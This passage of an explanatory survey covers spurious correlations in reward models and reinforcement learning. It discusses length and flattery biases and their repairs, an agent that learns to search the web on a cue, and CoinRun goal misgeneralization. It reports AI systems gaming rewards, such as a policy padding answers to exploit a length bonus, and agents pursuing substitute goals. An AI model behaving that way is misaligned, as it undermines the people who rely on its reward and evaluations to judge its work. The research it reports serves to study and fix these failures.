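| Average accuracy on IMDB film reviews that mention the concept | 73.9% | 88.0% | 57.6% |
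| Average discrimination score (lower is better) | 0.121 | 0.058 | 0.084 |

Most of these are large improvements, made without correcting any labels. On the film reviews, however, the conditional version reduced bias but made the model much less accurate. For length, policies trained with either version did better than those trained with an ordinary reward model and a length penalty, when a judge compared each policy's answers with the starting model's.

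The result for the planted phrase is weaker than it looks, because a prompt counts as free of the habit even if 49 of its 50 answers contain the phrase. The user's suggestion in these prompts was also always correct, so the phrase was true, and the test measured a verbal habit more than flattery. Actual agreement with users has proved harder to remove. Fein and colleagues identified a direction in each reward model's internal activity that corresponded to a bias, then deleted it. This reduced the biases about length and doubt with little loss of accuracy. It failed for agreement with the user, because when the models sided less with wrong suggestions, they also sided less with right ones or got worse in some other way.

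### Shortcuts that nobody has named

The MMD penalty works only on a factor that somebody has thought of. Yang and colleagues make this criticism and propose splitting the network's internal representation of an answer into two parts. The reward depends only on the first part. A second predictor learns to predict the annotators' choice from the other part, while training changes the representation to make that prediction fail. A third component learns to reconstruct the original representation from both parts, so that the second part can hold information about style or length.

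To test this, they planted a stock opening in 80 percent of the chosen answers and 20 percent of the rejected ones. On test answers where the opening carried no information, their model was 1.7 points less accurate than the same model trained on clean data, while an ordinary reward model lost 11.4 points. The objective does not fully explain this success, because it sorts information by whether it predicts the annotators' choice, and a planted opening does predict it. Only a limit on how much information the first part can hold discourages keeping the opening there.

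Ye and colleagues keep the list of named shortcuts but penalise several at once. A program counts characters and measures how varied the vocabulary is, and a language model rates qualities such as flattery from 0 to 10. Training then penalises the squared correlation between each measurement and the reward, along with a term for how similar the two answers in a pair are in these respects. The resulting reward model scored 87.8 on the benchmark RewardBench, compared with 83.6 for ordinary training of the same base model and 87.0 for the best rival method. The rewards it gave had almost no correlation with length, tone or flattery. On the hardest part of another benchmark, RM-Bench, it scored 46.9, while a rival of the same size scored 53.0.

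*DynaCF* changes the weight of each training pair instead. Simple rules alter the formatting, wordiness or tone of the chosen answer but leave its content alone. If the altered answer gets a very different score, or falls below the rejected one, the pair receives a high sensitivity s and a low weight:

w = max(0.1, 1 − s)

On the hard part of RM-Bench, this raised accuracy from 41.3 to 50.0 percent for a 4-billion-parameter model and from 49.8 to 54.4 percent for an 8-billion-parameter model. But calculating the weights only once, before training, lowered the smaller model's accuracy to 38.5 percent. Which pairs encourage a shortcut depends on what the network has already learned, so inspecting the data in advance can miss them even in this favourable setting.

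Pairs of equally good answers can also help reduce a model's reliance on shortcuts that no one has identified. Training the model to be indifferent between the two answers discourages it from using any feature in which they differ. *Selective Tie Learning* (2026) chooses which pairs to include by estimating how much each one affects the model's reliance on spurious features.

### The errors that remain

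A repaired reward model still makes mistakes, and reinforcement learning steers the policy toward them. Yang and colleagues compared their method with an earlier one called InfoRM. On familiar mathematics problems, InfoRM ranked 66.1 percent of answer pairs correctly, close to the ordinary reward model's 67.9 percent. But the policy trained on InfoRM solved only 48.0 percent of the problems, down from 66.9 percent before reinforcement learning, and its predicted reward diverged from its true accuracy. The policy trained on the ordinary reward model solved 67.8 percent, and the one trained on Yang and colleagues' model solved 74.0 percent.

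Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, prove that tests on a fixed set of answers cannot rule out such surprises. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same repair and the same test answers, but different starting policies. Any score computed on the test answers is the same in all four cases, even if it uses the true quality of each answer. After training, one policy has improved without acquiring a different bias, one has improved but acquired a different bias, one has acquired a different bias without improving, and one has simply become worse. The test answers cannot separate these cases because the trained policies write different answers.

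Measuring the policies' own answers does separate them, if the measurements cover true quality and the other biases as well as the one being repaired. Lamparth and colleagues reviewed 30 published works on repairing such biases, and none reported all of these measurements. They also re-examined one repair for length bias, which cut the average correlation between reward and length from 0.316 to 0.037 when all prompts were pooled. But a policy chooses between answers to the same prompt, and among those answers, four of the five reward models now had a negative correlation. In three of the four, it was larger in magnitude than the original correlation.

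None of these repairs would have helped with the upside-down Lego brick or with box surfing in hide-and-seek. A hand-written formula and a simulator's physics have no labelled pairs to rebalance and no learned representation to split, so somebody has to edit the code. For the policy, repairing a reward model is the same kind of remedy as editing the code, because it changes what the policy is rewarded for. Classification methods can make this repair only because the reward is itself a classifier.

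### A cue that calls the wrong tool

Agents can also learn spurious features directly. *Spurious Tool Use* trained a 7-billion-parameter model on 500 factual questions, which a web search helps to answer, and 500 mathematics problems, which call for running code. In each run, the researchers attached one cue to every question of one type. The cues for factual questions included a fake web-index label and an instruction to put the final answer between special tags. Training lasted 30 steps, and the model received a reward of 1 for a correct final answer and 0 otherwise. The researchers then compared how often the trained model searched the web on mathematics problems with and without the cue.

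After training with the web-index label, the model searched on 40.1 percent of school-level problems with the label and 0.9 percent of the same problems without it. Models trained without cues showed differences of less than two points. The instruction about tags had its largest effect on harder problems, where it raised the search rate by 21.7 points.

The reverse arrangement, in which the researchers attached programming cues to the mathematics problems, had almost no effect. The model did not start running code on the factual questions from its training source. The cue and the question type were perfectly correlated in both arrangements, so an audit of the data would have flagged both. The results probably differed because of what the model learned. Its accuracy on factual questions rose from about 45 to 75 percent during training, while its accuracy on mathematics stayed between 45 and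 50 percent. The cue's meaning also mattered, since attaching the programming cues to factual questions raised unneeded searches by at most 3.5 points.

Weakening the correlation, the remedy that follows from the spurious-correlation account, removed most of the habit without any change to the reward. On the harder problems, the instruction about tags raised the search rate by 11.7 points when 80 percent of the questions with that instruction were factual, but by only 0 to 2.1 points when 70 percent or fewer were. The exact threshold is uncertain because the researchers varied the strength of only one cue and trained once at each level.

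Their own remedy kept the cue on every factual question but changed the reward. A language model judged whether a competent model could have answered without each tool call, and each unnecessary call reduced the reward by 0.5. The search rate on mathematics problems fell to 0.3 percent or less, with or without the cue, and accuracy did not suffer. Under the original reward, a useless search carried no penalty as long as the final answer was right, so training did little to discourage it. The new reward penalizes such searches, but it depends on another learned judge, whose mistakes an agent might also exploit.

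### The coin at the end of the level

In goal misgeneralization, an agent remains competent in a new environment but pursues something other than what it is rewarded for. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) gave the first demonstrations with deep networks. Its best-known example uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of a level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and receives 10 points for reaching a coin and none for anything else. In training, the coin was always at the far right, against a wall.

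The researchers trained agents on 100,000 levels for 200 million time steps, then moved the coin to random places. The agents still dodged obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. The pattern was the same across ten random seeds. The agents missed the coin somewhat less often than they would have if they couldn't see it, so it still had some influence on their behavior.

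The coin had always been next to the end wall, so the agent might have learned either to head for the wall or to move right. Langosco and colleagues tested this by making the wall permeable. All 114 times the agent reached the wall, it passed through and kept moving right. But its critic, a network that predicts future reward, gave the highest value to positions just in front of the wall, so two parts of the agent had learned different substitutes for the coin.

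The 100,000 training levels varied in almost everything except the coin's position. When the researchers placed the coin at random in just 2 percent of the levels, the agents ignored it far less often. Agents in a maze needed more variation. They had to find a piece of cheese that was always in the top right corner, and they learned to go to the corner. When the researchers let the cheese appear anywhere in a region around that corner, agents kept relying on its usual location until the region was quite large.

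The spurious-correlation account describes these failures well because the level generator fixed the correlation before training, the agent could see both the coin and its surroundings, and only touching the coin caused the reward. Langosco and colleagues suggest that learning invariant predictors across varied environments might help an agent find the true cause of its reward. In CoinRun, that cause is also what the designer wants, so a method that finds it will point the agent towards the intended goal.

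These were small networks trained on arcade games, and later work has broadened the evidence. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) studies training that aims to minimize an agent's largest shortfall from the best policy. It also checks that the agents that failed were competently pursuing a substitute goal, which training had never rewarded as such. *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines whether the way an agent was trained predicts the goal it will follow elsewhere. It compares more than 100 training procedures and tests each resulting agent in over 250 unfamiliar environments.

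### Which rule earns more in training

In CoinRun, running right and going to the coin both earn 10 points on every training level, so the reward doesn't favour either. If the coin is moved in 2 percent of the levels, an agent that misses all of those coins averages 9.8 points, while one that seeks the coin can still average 10. More data and training then favour going to the coin, as intended. By contrast, the boat's loop earned more than a proper race, and further training favoured the loop. Langosco and colleagues also distinguish behaviour that results from a misspecified objective, which scores highly on the reward, from misgeneralization, which scores poorly on it in the new environment, so the reward can reveal the failure.

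The tool-use habit also began when two rules earned the same reward. At first, the cue appeared only on factual questions, so searching whenever the cue appeared led to the same actions as searching whenever a question needed facts. Adding mathematics problems with the cue makes the two rules lead to different actions, but the original reward penalises searching on the cue only when the extra search makes the answer worse.

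In reward modelling, either the intended rule or the spurious one can fit the labels better. The intended rule fits better in Wang and colleagues' test with the planted phrase, where a model that recognised correct answers would rank all of the pairs correctly and one that went only by the phrase would rank 80 percent correctly. But annotators may themselves prefer longer answers, and Wang and colleagues' causal diagram allows for this with a direct arrow from the spurious factor to the annotator's choice. A network that has learned this preference can then match the labels better than a perfect judge of quality, as in the earlier example of calves labelled as dogs.

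The MMD penalty can still help in such cases, but only because a person has decided that length should not count. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this in a footnote, where they explain that "true" causality means what the user believes to be true.

### A policy that exploits a length bias

The two kinds of failure occur together when a policy trains on a biased reward model. Suppose the reward model scores an answer by its quality, then adds 1 point per 100 words and 1.5 points for sounding certain. The table compares three answers a policy could give.

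| Answer | Quality | Words | Sounds certain | Score | Score without the length bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careful | 5 | 200 | No | 7 | 5 |
| Padded | 4 | 400 | No | 8 | 4 |
| Overconfident | 4 | 100 | Yes | 6.5 | 5.5 |

The reward model's bonus for length is an ordinary spurious correlation, learned from a fixed set of pairs. The policy exploits it by padding, which gets a higher reward than the careful answer. If the bonus applies to every prompt, training the policy on more varied prompts will not discourage padding, but removing the bonus from the reward model will. The spurious-correlation account therefore gives the right remedy, provided one applies it to the reward model. In this example, however, the overconfident answer gets the highest reward once the bonus is removed.

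Lamparth and colleagues observed a shift of this kind in a real model. They trained a 3-billion-parameter language model on a reward model's score minus a length penalty, using three penalty strengths, including zero, and four random seeds for each. Between no penalty and the strongest one, the average answer shrank from 204 to 170 tokens (word fragments), the model's expressed confidence rose from 0.80 to 0.84, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell from 0.56 to 0.41. Training without the penalty did not change confidence or accuracy, so the penalty caused the shift. This is likely partly because expressing doubt takes extra words, and reward models tend to give higher scores to answers that don't express it.

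Fein and colleagues count the same reward model among those that already over-correct for length, so the length bias that the penalty was meant to remove may have been weak or even reversed. Even so, the experiment shows that a fix can work as intended and still make the answers worse. Accuracy on multiple-choice questions did not change, so a team that checked only that and answer length would have missed the damage.
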